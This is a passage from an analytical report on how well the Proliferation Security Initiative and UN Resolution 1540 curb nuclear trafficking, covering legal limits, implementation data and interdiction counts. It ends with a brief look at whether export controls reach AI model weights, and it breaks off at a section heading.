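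The Council lifted these Iranian sanctions in January 2016, under the nuclear agreement of the previous year, but kept a "snapback" procedure for restoring them. Britain, France and Germany started that procedure in August 2025, and in their view the old resolutions came back into force at the end of September. The participants in the Tokyo exercise took the same view in December, promising to implement the "recently reapplied resolutions on Iran". Iran, Russia and China reject the snapback as invalid. Customs services in Japan or Germany can therefore use the restored measures if national law gives effect to them. China is unlikely to apply them in its ports or to order a ship under its flag to submit to a search.

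### What the Initiative cannot reach

The Initiative applies to commercial transport, not to government ships, aircraft or vehicles, which other states cannot lawfully interdict. This is a large gap given the Khan network's dealings with North Korea. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a Pakistani C-130 military transport plane that reportedly collected missile parts in North Korea in 2002. A government can protect a sensitive cargo by carrying it on its own aircraft, if it has one with the range.

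A state that lawfully boards a ship may still have to release the cargo, as happened with the So San's missiles, because it can seize the cargo only if the shipment breaks a law. UN sanctions now provide a legal basis for seizing North Korean missiles, provided that the seizing state has put the sanctions into its own legislation. The legal position has changed much less since 2002 for buyers that the Council has not sanctioned.

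China, India, Pakistan, Indonesia, South Africa and Brazil have not endorsed the Statement, and Russia is no longer listed as an endorser. These states can still cooperate in particular cases. The United States has approached China, for example, about North Korean flights to Iran through Chinese airspace. But their absence makes help less predictable along some important routes, including the Indonesian straits.

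In 2005, Cirincione and Williams imagined a shipment of centrifuge parts going from Malaysia through Dubai to Iran on a Colombian ship. Even then, Colombia could have consented to a search and the Emirates could have acted in their own port, so the two analysts went too far in concluding that the Initiative "could not legally stop the shipment". None of these countries was a core participant at the time, but Malaysia, the Emirates and Colombia have all since endorsed the Statement. The route is therefore better covered, although Colombia has no boarding agreement with the United States and could still refuse a search.

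### Is the Initiative lawful, and is it fair?

Ahlström reports that China's main legal objection was that the Initiative might involve actions that international law did not authorize. Russia had the same worry. When it joined in 2004, its foreign ministry said it would take part with regard to international law, its own legislation and the non-proliferation interests it shared with its partners. Other critics argued that the Initiative was undermining the United Nations, or that it needed a Council resolution to be legitimate.

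Dunne replies that the Statement repeatedly limits participants to actions consistent with national and international law. He also points to support within the UN. In December 2004 a panel appointed by Secretary-General Kofi Annan said that all states should be encouraged to join, and the following year Annan praised the Initiative for helping "to fill a gap in our defences". This support is good evidence against the claim that the Initiative undermines the UN, but Annan's praise could not make any particular boarding lawful.

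The limits in the Statement only partly answer the legal objection. Because of them, endorsing the Statement is lawful, and a participant who boards a ship illegally cannot use it as an excuse. But they do not settle what the law is where states disagree, as they do over innocent passage. Nor do they show whether participants keep their promise, since outsiders rarely learn about the operations. Dunne himself questions the search of the So San, because a right to check a ship's nationality does not easily extend to searching its hold. Navies could still be using the nationality check to justify searches without the public knowing.

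The complaint about selectivity is harder to answer. The participants in an operation decide for themselves who is "of proliferation concern", without a common list or a neutral body to review their choices. Israel, which never joined the NPT and is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, has endorsed the Statement. A government that is not an American ally may reasonably suspect that the treatment of a cargo depends on who is buying it. North Korea, the most obvious target, said in 2009 that it would regard South Korea's participation as a declaration of war.

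A related complaint is that a small group of states makes the rules. India has sent observers to exercises but has not joined, and Indian officials reportedly objected early on to a core group that set terms for everyone else. The core group disbanded in 2005, but the experts group that replaced it still had no members from Africa or the Middle East in 2013. Dunne accepts that the criticism will continue as long as membership has two tiers. He would like the experts group to admit more states with busy transshipment ports, which would help with both enforcement and fairness.

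Supporters can fairly reply that the selectivity has limited legal consequences. If Washington calls a company a proliferator, no other participant has to agree, and a flag state or port state can refuse to help. Dunne also thinks that the Statement's vagueness helped the initiative attract so many members, because each government could endorse its own interpretation. A stricter definition of "proliferation concern" might be fairer, but governments would have to agree on it first.

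The Security Council can make that choice with more authority, as it has for North Korea. But any permanent member can veto new sanctions, and the dispute over Iran shows that the members may not agree on which existing sanctions are in force. For most other buyers, participants will have to keep relying on their own judgement.

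## How far have states put Resolution 1540 into practice?

Officials who stop a suspect cargo usually need a national law that lets them keep it, and Resolution 1540 was meant to ensure that every country had one. Governments supply most of the UN's figures on their progress. These figures are a fair guide to which states have relevant laws but a poor guide to which states enforce them.

### Counting reports

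By 20 April 2006, almost eighteen months after the deadline, only 129 of the UN's 191 members had sent a first report, according to the 1540 Committee (2006). Ten years later, 17 of 193 states had still not sent one. A report from Mozambique brought the number of states that had reported to 185 by March 2022, according to a United Nations summary of a Council meeting. That number had not changed four years later, although the Committee had written to the remaining eight states again in September 2025.

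A first report can consist largely of plans, and a state need not update it, so the total of 185 does not show that compliance is nearly complete. Liberia last submitted a report in 2013. According to UNODA, a UN official was discussing a revision with the government in April 2026. Liberia has one of the world's largest ship registries, so its transport laws matter more than its size suggests, and a report from 2013 is weak evidence of what those laws are now.

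The Committee's other published totals are also mostly about paperwork. By March 2026, 157 states had named a national point of contact for the Committee to write to, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing from an independent organisation that follows the Council.

A voluntary action plan takes more effort, because a government has to set out its priorities and how it will meet them. Only 39 states had submitted one by November 2025, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025). Costa Rica held its first workshop on a plan in August 2025 and a second in April 2026, with German funding. More than 40 people from nearly 20 ministries and institutions attended the second, and the plan was still unfinished.

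### What the matrix records

The Committee's experts also use the national reports to fill in its implementation matrices, as the Nautilus Institute's *The UN Security Council Resolution 1540* explains. Each state's matrix divides the resolution's binding paragraphs into many specific measures, such as an export licence requirement, a transshipment control or a catch-all control, with separate columns for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The experts look for each measure in the state's report and in other official sources. If they find a law that seems to cover it, they enter an X and cite the law. They enter a question mark if the text they found is not clearly relevant.

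The Committee warns that an X in these matrices does not necessarily mean that a state has fully met its obligation. It describes the matrices as a reference for discussions with governments and for arranging technical help, not as a tool for measuring compliance.

A matrix for Malaysia in 2003 would have had no entry for nuclear export licensing, revealing the gap that SCOPE's exports went through. The country's 2010 law would now justify an entry, even if Malaysia had no licensing officer who could recognise a centrifuge part.

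The enforcement columns in the 1540 Committee's matrix mainly record whether the law provides penalties, so a government can fill them without ever having prosecuted anyone. Similarly, a customs law counts towards border controls even if officers inspect very few containers.

An empty space is also ambiguous. The state may have no such law, or it may have one that the experts have not found, perhaps because the government never sent it. Even a confirmed gap is not necessarily a breach. A state with no controls on transit or transshipment fails to meet a binding duty, but one without a catch-all control, which the resolution does not mention, may still reasonably claim to comply.

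The share of measures that states have adopted is hard to interpret, whether for one country or for the world. A worldwide percentage gives a law in a country with almost no relevant industry the same weight as one in the United Arab Emirates, which handles far more of the world's cargo. The percentage can also rise because the experts have searched more thoroughly for existing laws, even if no country has passed a new one.

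### The comprehensive reviews

The Committee has used the matrices in three comprehensive reviews. The first resulted from Resolution 1810 of April 2008, which extended the Committee's mandate by three years and asked it to consider such a review, according to Security Council Report's *November 2022 Monthly Forecast* (2022). The Committee met for the review from 30 September to 2 October 2009. According to the Stanley Center, several research institutes organised an event to contribute to the review and invited the Committee's members and experts.

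That first review already identified the main weakness of the UN's figures, saying that "effective implementation means enforcing the law" as well as adopting it (quoted in International Peace Institute, 2012). But the matrices continued to record mostly whether states had adopted laws.

The 1540 Committee's *Report of the Committee established pursuant to Security Council resolution 1540 (2004)* (2011) described an "upward trend" since July 2008 in the measures states were taking. The trend was probably real, since Malaysia and others passed major laws in those years. But the Committee said it had "facilitated and documented" the trend, so it was partly assessing its own work.

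The second review began in 2015, with a report due by November 2016. The Committee analysed how states were meeting their obligations and held formal consultations with governments, international organisations and civil society, according to a summary record from the 1540 Committee. Its report found increases in first reports, additional reports, visits to states, points of contact and action plans. These increases suggest better contact with the Committee, which is easier to achieve than better controls but may lead to them. The report also noted that some states needed help building capacity.

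The third review took much longer. Preparations were under way by February 2020, according to the 1540 Committee's meeting log. The experts spent that year consulting governments on updates to their matrices, and in June 2021 they gave the Committee an analysis of the new data. The pandemic disrupted the schedule, and the open consultations did not take place until 31 May to 2 June 2022. When the review ended late that year, some of its information was probably well over a year old.

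In March 2023 the 1540 Committee's chair told the Security Council that the review had found "steady progress", but acknowledged that implementation was complicated "across obligations, weapons categories and regions" (*Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair*, 2023). The older treaties probably explain some of the differences between weapon types. A state could enter in its matrix the criminal laws it had already passed under the Chemical Weapons Convention, while the nuclear provisions often required new ones.

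States have implemented some obligations more fully than others for a similar reason. A country that already has a customs service and a criminal code can claim some border controls and penalties fairly quickly, but rules on brokering or proliferation finance usually require new legislation and officials with specialist knowledge. Kazakhstan's long delay over brokering rules fits this pattern.

### An independent index

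The Institute for Science and International Security in Washington produces the Peddling Peril Index to measure some of what the matrix leaves out. The index ranks about 200 countries and territories by their controls on sensitive trade. Each receives points for its international commitments, legislation, ability to monitor trade, ability to prevent proliferation financing, and enforcement. Even the highest-ranked states have fallen well short of the maximum score.

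The index is better suited than the matrix to comparing states, because it is designed to rank them and its compilers do not need the consent of 15 governments. But few governments publish how many licences they refuse or how many suspect cargoes they stop, so the index relies partly on indirect evidence of enforcement, such as general indicators of corruption. A government that publishes little may therefore score worse than one with similar controls that publishes a lot.

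The total also depends on how many points the compilers give each category, which is a matter of judgement. A good score does not mean that traffickers avoid a country. Germany adopted catch-all controls early, but its engineering companies make the sort of equipment a weapons programme needs, so procurement agents have good reason to keep trying there.

### Why do some states do more than others?

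Diplomats most often blame a lack of capacity. At the Council's meeting in March 2026, several members said uneven capacity and limited access to technical help were holding back implementation, particularly in developing countries. This is plausible, because an export control system needs people who can draft the law, assess machinery and train customs officers, and many governments would rather use those people for more urgent work.

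Small island states find the resolution especially hard to implement. In February 2026 UNODA's support unit for the resolution proposed a project for them, citing their geographic, economic and institutional difficulties. The Marshall Islands has only about 40,000 people, but it runs one of the three largest ship registries in the world. It cannot reasonably ignore the resolution's provisions on transport, but it has very few officials to carry them out.

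Fewer governments ask for help than one might expect if lack of capacity were the only problem. The Committee tries to match requests with offers, and by November 2025, 46 states and 20 organisations had offered assistance, but only five new requests had arrived that year. A year earlier the Committee had counted 33 requests from 24 states. Some governments may have too few staff to prepare a request, while others may not care enough about the subject to send one.

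The offers may also be less useful than their number suggests. In November 2024 the Committee approved changes meant to speed up the matching, which implies that members thought it too slow. UNODA describes the funding environment as "increasingly constrained and competitive", so an organisation listed as a provider may not have money for a particular project.

The effect of the assistance is hard to judge because governments have to ask for it, and those that ask are probably already more willing to change their laws. If a government later passes an export control act, the training may have helped, or the government may have been about to pass it anyway. UNODA reports that a course in India in February 2026 brought together more than 20 officials from nine countries, but judging its effect would require knowing what they did differently when they went home.

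Lack of capacity is also a poor explanation for why richer states were slow. The United Arab Emirates could have afforded a licensing office well before it passed its export control law in 2007. American pressure seems to have influenced the timing more than the UN resolution did, both there and in Malaysia. However, the Khan network used both countries, so they are not a representative sample.

Exposure to trade can make a government more or less willing to implement the resolution. A transshipment port may lose business if inspections delay cargo, which gives its government a reason to do as little as possible. But a country that wants foreign companies to send it advanced equipment has a reason to show that the equipment will not end up in a weapons programme. Singapore may have passed its early law for this second reason.

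A deputy secretary-general of ASEAN made the same argument at a legal forum in Manila in March 2026, saying that the need for export controls was becoming clearer as ASEAN's members became more involved in global supply chains. ASEAN was preparing a leaders' declaration on the subject, although five of its members still had no export control law.

### A committee that works by consensus

The 1540 Committee's consensus rule has repeatedly held up even routine work. The Committee relies on a Group of Experts, which should have nine members, to fill in the matrices, visit states and handle requests for assistance. At a Council meeting in 2023, several speakers complained that efforts to fill vacancies in the group had been blocked for almost a year, according to the United Nations.

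Some new experts had arrived by the middle of 2024, but in March 2026 the group had only six members, and the Committee was still considering candidates for the other three posts. The Secretary-General had appointed one of the six, Luiz Carlos de Faria of Brazil, as coordinator in January.

The United States and Russia disagree about how freely the experts should work. The experts' proposals currently go ahead only if no Committee member objects. According to Security Council Report, the United States wants less of this oversight, while Russia wants the experts to act under the Committee's strict direction. In November 2025 Russia accused others of trying to expand the group's activities beyond its mandate. The United States complained that opposition from one Council member, apparently unnamed but most likely Russia, had prevented experts from attending regional meetings. The Committee had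 already discussed in March 2021 how it approved the experts' participation in such events.

Russia's position has some basis in history. Many governments accepted the resolution in 2004 on the understanding that the Council would not use it to inspect or coerce them, and an expert group that set its own agenda might gradually become a kind of inspectorate. In 2023 Russia also warned that giving the Committee a larger part in counter-terrorism could lead to interference in states' domestic affairs. But interference is much harder to see when a government or regional organisation has invited an expert to a workshop, and blocking that visit mostly hurts the states that wanted the advice.

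The Committee had an especially bad start to 2025. Laura Navalta of Britain's mission to the UN told UNODA that members failed to agree on a programme of work after six revisions of the draft. The Council was also late in appointing committee chairs, so each month's Council president chaired all the committees. The 1540 Committee's log lists no formal meeting between 2 December 2024 and 17 June 2025.

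The Committee's work then picked up, with five formal meetings between June and November and the adoption of a multi-year outreach programme. The Committee also completed its guide to export controls, whose format and topic it had begun discussing in April 2023. Over the whole year, it took part in 26 outreach events.

Members agreed on the 2026 programme more easily. Britain, the Committee's vice-chair since 2011, produced a single draft, which they adopted with minor changes. Navalta said the draft had deliberately avoided subjects likely to cause disagreement. This got the Committee working again but presumably left the dispute over the experts for later.

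The Council had still not appointed a chair by the Committee's annual briefing on 16 March 2026, so the United States gave the briefing as that month's Council president. In UNODA's June newsletter, Navalta was still calling for the Council to appoint chairs quickly and for members to fill the vacant expert posts.

### The review due in 2027

In Resolution 2663 of November 2022, the Council extended the Committee's mandate to the end of November 2032 and asked for another comprehensive review by December 2027. In December 2025, the Committee agreed how to conduct the review. Its experts then began updating the matrices and invited states to send new information by the end of May 2026.

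On 29 June the experts briefed the director of UNODA on their preparations. UN staff cuts have slowed translation, and the group is short of members. Some governments are using the review to check their own records. Britain, for example, plans to redo its matrix with several departments. Work with individual states has also continued. In July 2026 the Gambia's defence ministry and UNODA opened a two-day workshop on the resolution, according to The Point's *Gambia strengthens national security framework through UN Resolution 1540 implementations* (2026).

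The Committee discussed the template for the matrices twice in the second half of 2025. A new template could show implementation more accurately, but adding or removing categories would make the results harder to compare with those of 2022. The most useful addition would be evidence of enforcement, such as the number of licences refused, shipments held and exporters prosecuted. Governments could supply those figures without revealing much about individual cases, although some would have no enforcement to report.

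## Have the two measures reduced nuclear trafficking?

A country can pass good laws and host exercises while traffickers go on using its ports, so the two measures are better judged by whether less equipment now reaches weapons programmes. Most of the public evidence concerns the Proliferation Security Initiative, because American officials have sometimes said how many shipments it helped to stop. The 1540 Committee counts laws and reports but does not count shipments.

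### The American counts

On 31 May 2005, the Initiative's second anniversary, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice announced that the United States and ten partners had "quietly cooperated on 11 successful efforts" in the previous nine months. Some had involved shipments to Iran, but she declined to give details. Denmark's ambassador in Washington said at the same event that missile shipments had "fallen significantly" since the Initiative began. Wade Boese reports both statements in *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented*, an article for Arms Control Today that summer, but gives no figures to support the ambassador's claim.

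The Congressional Research Service records two later counts by Robert Joseph, then the State Department's under secretary for arms control. In June 2006 he said participants had worked together on "roughly two dozen separate occasions" between April 2005 and April 2006 to prevent transfers to weapons programmes. The next month he said the Initiative had played a key role in helping to stop more than 30 shipments.

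The three figures are compatible, since eleven and two dozen, for periods that overlap by about two months, add up to a little over 30. But that leaves almost nothing for the Initiative's first year, although Joseph's example, the BBC China, dates from October 2003, within that year. The figures may also count different things, since an "effort" could be a single warning or could cover several shipments.

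Other writers then made the claims sound firmer. Rice had said only that governments cooperated on 11 efforts, but the Congressional Research Service paraphrased her as saying that the Initiative was responsible for 11 interdictions. RUSI's *The nuclear black market*, an article from the mid-2000s, gives 11 as the total by mid-2005, although Rice's figure covered only nine months.

In May 2008 Joseph and a former White House colleague wrote that "dozens of interdictions" had slowed nuclear and missile programmes in Asia and the Middle East. Their implied example was again the BBC China.

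### Five cases from 2005 to 2007

That same month, US officials described five cases to foreign governments at a conference in Washington. The State Department later gave the briefing paper to some outsiders, including Boese, who summarised it in *Interdiction Initiative Successes Assessed*.

| Date | Cargo and destination | How governments stopped it | Law they relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2005 | Coolers usable in Iran's heavy-water reactor programme | The United States warned a European government, which refused an export licence | A national law on such exports to Iran |
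| November 2006 | Chromium-nickel steel plates from an Asian company to Iran, reportedly usable in missiles | A third country stopped the plates and returned them to the supplier's country | Security Council Resolution 1696 |
| February 2007 | Eight vibration test systems and eight humidity chambers of American origin, bound for Syria and usable for testing missile parts | Port authorities acted on a tip, seized the equipment and returned it to the United States | Not stated |
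| April 2007 | Sodium perchlorate for Iran, usable in solid rocket propellant | The shipment went to an Asian port instead, and the government there sent it back | Security Council Resolution 1737 |
| June 2007 | Suspected missile-related cargo from North Korea to Syria | After an American warning, a country refused to let the Syrian plane cross its airspace | Security Council Resolution 1718 |

Only the coolers were for a nuclear programme. Heavy-water reactors are a good source of plutonium for bombs, so the refusal may have mattered. The European government had a warning from abroad and an export law that let officials act on it, which Malaysia lacked in 2003. But the law dealt specifically with exports to Iran, and nothing in Boese's summary suggests that the government passed it because of Resolution 1540.

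The other four cases concerned missiles. The steel plates case shows that a willing government may need little legal authority to stop a shipment. Resolution 1696 only called on states to prevent such transfers, and the country that stopped the plates sent them back. The test equipment case most resembled the Khan network's methods, because a foreign firm acted as middleman for the Syrian buyer. American re-export rules probably also applied to the equipment.

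In the sodium perchlorate case, officials could cite the buyer, an Iranian entity that Resolution 1737 had barred from receiving certain missile technology. The Syrian plane never made its trip, so nobody could confirm what it was going to collect.

None of the five cases required a boarding at sea. Three relied on Security Council resolutions about Iran or North Korea, which, unlike Resolution 1540, gave officials a particular country or buyer to act against. Boese points out that four of the transactions broke national or international rules anyway, so nobody can know whether governments would have stopped them without the Initiative.

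The US government also chose which cases to disclose. It may have held back stronger ones to protect its sources, or the cases it disclosed may have been the strongest it had.

### Did the BBC China seizure belong to the Initiative?

For years the BBC China was the American government's main example of the Initiative's success. In February 2004 Rice, then national security adviser, said it had "already proven its worth" by stopping the shipment. John Bolton said the seizure had played a major and perhaps decisive part in Libya's decision to give up its weapons programmes.

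John Wolf, who was assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation at the time, disagreed. He told Arms Control Today in May 2005 that the operation was "separate" from the Initiative and came out of earlier efforts to track the Khan network. A foreign official who knew about the operation said governments had acted "in the spirit of PSI", but that it was not a PSI operation.

The administration then softened its claim slightly. On 27 May 2005 Rice had called the seizure a very important success of the Initiative, while wrongly naming North Korea as the source of the cargo. Four days later she said only that the Initiative had provided a "framework for action". Her spokesman, Richard Boucher, said that other efforts against Libya and Khan had also contributed and that the Initiative had been at an early stage. Stephen Rademaker, another State Department official, argued that nobody could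 say whether an interdiction involving several participants was a PSI interdiction. He would count any such operation as a success for the Initiative.

Wolf's version fits the dates better. American and British intelligence had penetrated the network before the seizure, and the first eleven governments had published the Initiative's principles only a month earlier. Germany and Italy were among the eleven, which may have made it easier to ask for their help, but Germany had stopped suspect shipments before the Initiative existed. Wolf also did not seem to want to belittle the Initiative, since he called it a "very important initiative if made to work".

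The seizure could have been important to Libya's decision even if the Initiative contributed very little to the seizure. According to Daniel Salisbury's article for RUSI, the seizure gave Washington and London physical proof that they could show the Libyans without revealing much about their agents, and it left Muammar Gaddafi less room to bargain. Cirincione and Williams credit the Initiative with only a minor role, alongside years of negotiation.

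### Why the counts mislead

Secrecy is the most obvious problem. In June 2008 American officials said that even they didn't know about every operation, because participants keep some secret from one another. Two years earlier, an official had refused to say whether the ship-boarding agreements had ever been used to intercept a weapons cargo, according to Arms Control Today's *Interdiction Initiative Results Obscure*. The true number of interdictions could therefore be higher or lower than officials have claimed.

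Officials also attributed successes to the Initiative loosely. One said at the June 2008 briefing that a PSI success is when "you stop anything from going to a proliferation destination". By that definition, a routine seizure by any participant would count, even if the Initiative played no part in it. The official who spoke to Arms Control Today in 2006 was more modest, saying that the United States had long been doing interdictions and that the Initiative was a better way of doing them.

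Even an accurate count of interdictions would be hard to interpret. The Congressional Research Service notes that a rise might come from more trafficking or better intelligence. A fall might mean that traffickers had given up or had found better ways to hide. Nobody knows how many shipments got through, either. Stopping 30 shipments would do far more to hinder a weapons programme if 40 had been sent than if 3,000 had.

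A buyer can also replace the goods after a shipment is stopped. Iran may have bought similar coolers elsewhere, and it kept building its heavy-water reactor at Arak for years after the European government refused the licence. Measuring the effect of an interdiction requires knowing how long the buyer took to replace the goods, how much the replacements cost and how much worse they were. Intelligence agencies may have such estimates for a few cases, but the official counts do not include them.

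### What the auditors found

In a classified 2006 report, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, first recommended creating indicators to measure the Initiative's results. Congress repeated the recommendation in a law the next year. According to GAO's public follow-up, *Nonproliferation* (2008), none of the agencies involved had adopted any such indicators.

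A further audit, *Proliferation Security Initiative* (2012), found that four agencies, including the State and Defense departments, still had no indicators that could systematically measure progress. They had led or joined 22 meetings, exercises and other activities in three years but could not show what these had achieved. The FBI's goal was to attend at least one exercise a year. The State Department missed its 2009 target of 100 endorsing countries and set no target for the following two years.

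Officials told the auditors that the Initiative builds the capacity to carry out interdictions, but that "actual interdictions are not performed as part of PSI". They could not credit successful interdictions to it, partly because so many other programmes had the same purpose. This describes how the Initiative works more accurately than Rice or Joseph did. But if it is right, the earlier counts are not evidence of the Initiative's results.

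The GAO suggested a more indirect approach, in which agencies could record who attended a course on gaps in national law, what they learned and whether their governments later changed the law. The State Department rejected the recommendation and said the Initiative must not "grade" its members, because they join voluntarily and have very different abilities. That is a reasonable diplomatic concern, but the department could have kept the assessments private.

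The GAO records in its later notes on the *Proliferation Security Initiative* audit that Congress ended the annual reporting requirement in 2015. By then, the Defense and State departments had offered a collection of training tools and good practices as their framework for assessing results. The GAO closed its recommendations as implemented, although the State Department's framework contained no performance measures and the department still thought useful ones were impossible.

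The Initiative is cheap. The Defense Department reported spending about $519,000 on it in one year, not counting salaries, ship fuel and other running costs. A few useful interdictions might justify that expense, so the lack of proof that the Initiative has reduced trafficking is a weak argument for abandoning it.

### What happened to the trade after 2004?

Salisbury said in 2023 that no private network quite like Khan's had come to light since 2004, and that there had been no interdiction as significant as that of the BBC China. Other kinds of nuclear trade continued, however.

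A mid-2000s RUSI article describes a 55-page assessment that an unnamed European intelligence agency compiled from British, French, German and Belgian material. The agency believed remnants of Khan's network were still active and that larger networks existed. It counted over 200 firms, institutes and official bodies in Iran that were developing weapons or buying what the work required. It also reported that Pakistan's nuclear sector was trying to buy more than it needed for spare parts. These claims came from secret sources and are hard to check, but they describe a busy market soon after both measures began.

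The clearest failure was North Korea's supply of a nuclear reactor to Syria. Israel bombed the reactor in September 2007, while it was still under construction. Three months earlier, a friendly government had refused airspace to the Syrian plane bound for North Korea, apparently because of concern about missiles. Neither measure could do much to stop a deal that both governments wanted.

Iran bought from private suppliers through its own agents. From 2009 a Chinese trader, Sihai Cheng, helped send an Iranian company more than 1,000 American-made pressure transducers, sensors that can measure gas pressure in centrifuge plants. Accomplices at the manufacturer's Shanghai subsidiary obtained export licences with false information about the customers. In January 2016 an American court sentenced Cheng to nine years in prison. The United States had a strict law but enforced it only after the sensors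 had reached Iran.

A UN panel of experts monitored the sanctions on Iran until they were lifted in 2016. In 2014 it reported fewer detected attempts to buy banned goods. It thought the nuclear negotiations might explain this, or that Iran might have become better at hiding its purchases. The next year, Britain told the panel about an active Iranian nuclear procurement network linked to two centrifuge companies under sanctions. So at least part of the decline may have come from attempts going undetected rather than from Iran making fewer of them.

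A similar panel on North Korea reported in 2021 that the country was still seeking material and technology abroad for its nuclear and missile programmes. Russia vetoed the panel's renewal in March 2024, and that October eleven governments set up their own monitoring team outside the United Nations. In 2025 the team published reports on North Korea's computer crime and its military trade with Russia. It estimated that North Korean hackers had stolen at least $2.8 billion in cryptocurrency between January 2024 and September 2025. The money can pay for weapons parts, and neither port inspections nor boarding agreements can stop the theft.

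Stopping one shipment may do little to prevent later ones. An Asian government turned back a shipment of sodium perchlorate in April 2007, but in early 2025 two Iranian ships brought the same chemical from China to Iran. European intelligence officials reportedly identified further shipments, totalling about 2,000 tonnes, after the UN sanctions on Iran returned in September. Two months later, according to press accounts, American forces boarded a ship sailing from China to Iran in the Indian Ocean and seized military-related cargo. These cases concern missiles and conventional weapons, so they are only indirect evidence about nuclear trade, but they show that Iran can still buy in bulk when the exporting country does not stop the sale.

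### Can statistics isolate the effect?

The largest public collection of cases is in *Investigating 21st Century Proliferation Pathways* (Starks 2024), a doctoral thesis at the University of Georgia. Starks coded 816 documents that the US Commerce Department had released on export violations since 2007. He counted each route that a type of item took from the United States to its destination as one observation. This produced 1,397 observations, the latest from 2022. The items include firearms and ordinary commercial goods as well as dual-use goods.

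Iran was the most common destination. About 70% of the observations were direct exports, and fewer than 3% passed through two intermediate countries. The United Arab Emirates accounted for over a quarter of the times a country served as an intermediary. Diversion continued there after the Emirates passed their first export control law in 2007, but the data do not show how much there was before.

Starks then treated the dual-use cases as a network, with countries as points and illegal transfers as links. He compared the real network with many simulated ones to find what makes a link between two countries more likely. Ordinary regression would have treated each transfer as independent, which is unrealistic when a trafficker picks Dubai because goods can be sent on from there to Iran.

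He found that a country's economic globalisation and its distance from other countries affected its chance of involvement. He also found mixed evidence that countries belonging to more export control groups, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, were more likely to receive illegal transfers. Members of these groups also tend to have advanced industries that import a lot of sensitive equipment, which could explain the link without the groups having failed.

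The study cannot show whether trafficking has fallen since 2004 because it has no earlier cases for comparison. Its information on each country's economy and memberships comes from 2008 alone. It covers only American exports that investigators detected and the government made public. A recorded violation might mean that enforcement worked or that the goods had already arrived. Starks also had to drop ten places from the statistical model, including North Korea and Hong Kong, because of missing data. Only 72 observations concerned software or technology rather than physical goods, which he thinks is probably because such transfers are hard to detect.

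Broader research on which countries acquire nuclear weapons finds that those receiving sensitive nuclear help from abroad are more likely to do so, which supports the idea of restricting supply. Bell et al. (2023) argue that American efforts against proliferation have been "collectively successful" and have helped keep proliferation slow. But those efforts include alliances and pressure on individual governments, so their combined success is weak evidence about the effect of either the Initiative or Resolution 1540.

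CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* asks whether statistics can isolate the effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The effect of Resolution 1540 is probably harder to isolate, because the resolution bound every UN member on the same day, leaving no exempt countries for comparison. A researcher could compare countries before and after they passed their own export laws, but a government may pass a law because traffickers have been using its ports. Comparing members of the Initiative with non-members could skew results in the opposite direction, because governments that already want to stop suspect cargo are more likely to join.

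### Why has nobody exposed another Khan network?

The explanation most favourable to the two measures is that they deterred traffickers. Malaysia and the Emirates now have laws that they lacked in 2003, and a middleman must assume that more governments are sharing information about him. Wolf thought the Initiative made proliferation harder and left fewer routes for it. Banks and suppliers may also have become more careful. But the punishments for Khan's associates were mostly light, and Pakistan pardoned Khan himself, so their treatment was not much of a deterrent.

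A shortage of customers probably explains the absence of another network like Khan's better than the two measures do. Libya, Khan's biggest customer, gave up seeking nuclear weapons in December 2003. Few other governments have wanted them since, and even fewer have had to buy nearly everything needed to make them. Sellers like Khan are also rare, because few people have, as he did, access to a working enrichment programme, decades of contacts with suppliers and unusual freedom from supervision. Only one such network is known from before 2004, so two decades without another are weak evidence that the new rules deterred anybody.

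Iran and North Korea, the two most determined buyers, also needed a private wholesaler less because they had their own engineers and purchasing agents. Salisbury writes that both countries used methods Khan had developed to supply Pakistan in the 1970s and 1980s. He adds that more technical information is now public and that more companies can make high-quality dual-use parts. Tighter controls may have encouraged states to buy for themselves, but both countries were already doing this before 2004, so the two measures can't have caused it.

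Another network may also exist without anyone outside the intelligence services knowing. Khan's network had been selling for about 17 years before the public learned the full story. An equally careful network that began in 2010 might still be secret today. Sales of designs and software would be especially hard to detect. A customer trying to build a whole enrichment plant would have more trouble hiding it, though Iran kept Natanz from inspectors until 2003.

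These explanations can all be partly true, but the evidence is strongest for the lack of customers and the growth of state procurement. The two measures probably made trafficking slower and more expensive in some places. *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), which the Office of Technology Assessment wrote for Congress ten years before Resolution 1540, said that export controls in general could not completely block proliferation but could give other efforts more time, and that their benefits were hard to measure. The refusal of the coolers in 2005 may have caused some delay, but no public estimate shows how much.

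Salisbury thinks the next large supplier could be North Korea, which has mastered much of the nuclear fuel cycle, needs money and has sold nuclear technology before. Its leaders would almost certainly have to approve such sales, and they could send the goods on government aircraft, where the Initiative could not intercept them.

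## Do present export controls reach AI model weights?

Resolution 1540 and the Proliferation Security Initiative mainly concern goods carried by ship, truck or plane. But some of the Khan network's most sensitive goods were electronic files, and an AI model is also a file. Its weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that a developer sets by training the model on huge amounts of data. They hold most of what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy and suitable equipment can run the model, and the developer cannot monitor or stop them.

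The size of the file is roughly the number of weights times the space each one takes up. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2025, has about a trillion weights and takes up about a terabyte at one byte per weight. The leading American companies don't disclose the size of their models, which may be several times larger. A terabyte fits on a portable drive and takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit connection.

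The holder also needs software and chips with enough memory to run the model. Free programs can run most published models, but a secret one may depend on its developer's own code. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of memory, just enough for a model like Kimi K2, and costs a few hundred thousand dollars. Serving millions of customers takes many thousands of chips, but a buyer who wanted a single working copy would have a much easier time than Libya did with its crates of centrifuge parts, because many engineers know how to run a large model.

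### How weights spread

An outsider or an employee can steal a developer's model weights, and someone with lawful access can leak them. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. A year later the French company Mistral said an employee of one of its customers had leaked a model.

Developers authorise other transfers. A company may store its weights in a foreign data centre to serve customers there, which leaves their security partly dependent on the host, or it may publish them for anyone to download. Publication is by far the largest channel. Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* reports that Alibaba's Qwen models have passed a billion downloads.

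A customer who uses a model over the internet receives only its answers, while the weights stay on the provider's computers. American officials have also tried to control this kind of access, and much of the legal argument in 2026 has been about whether they can.

### The control of January 2025

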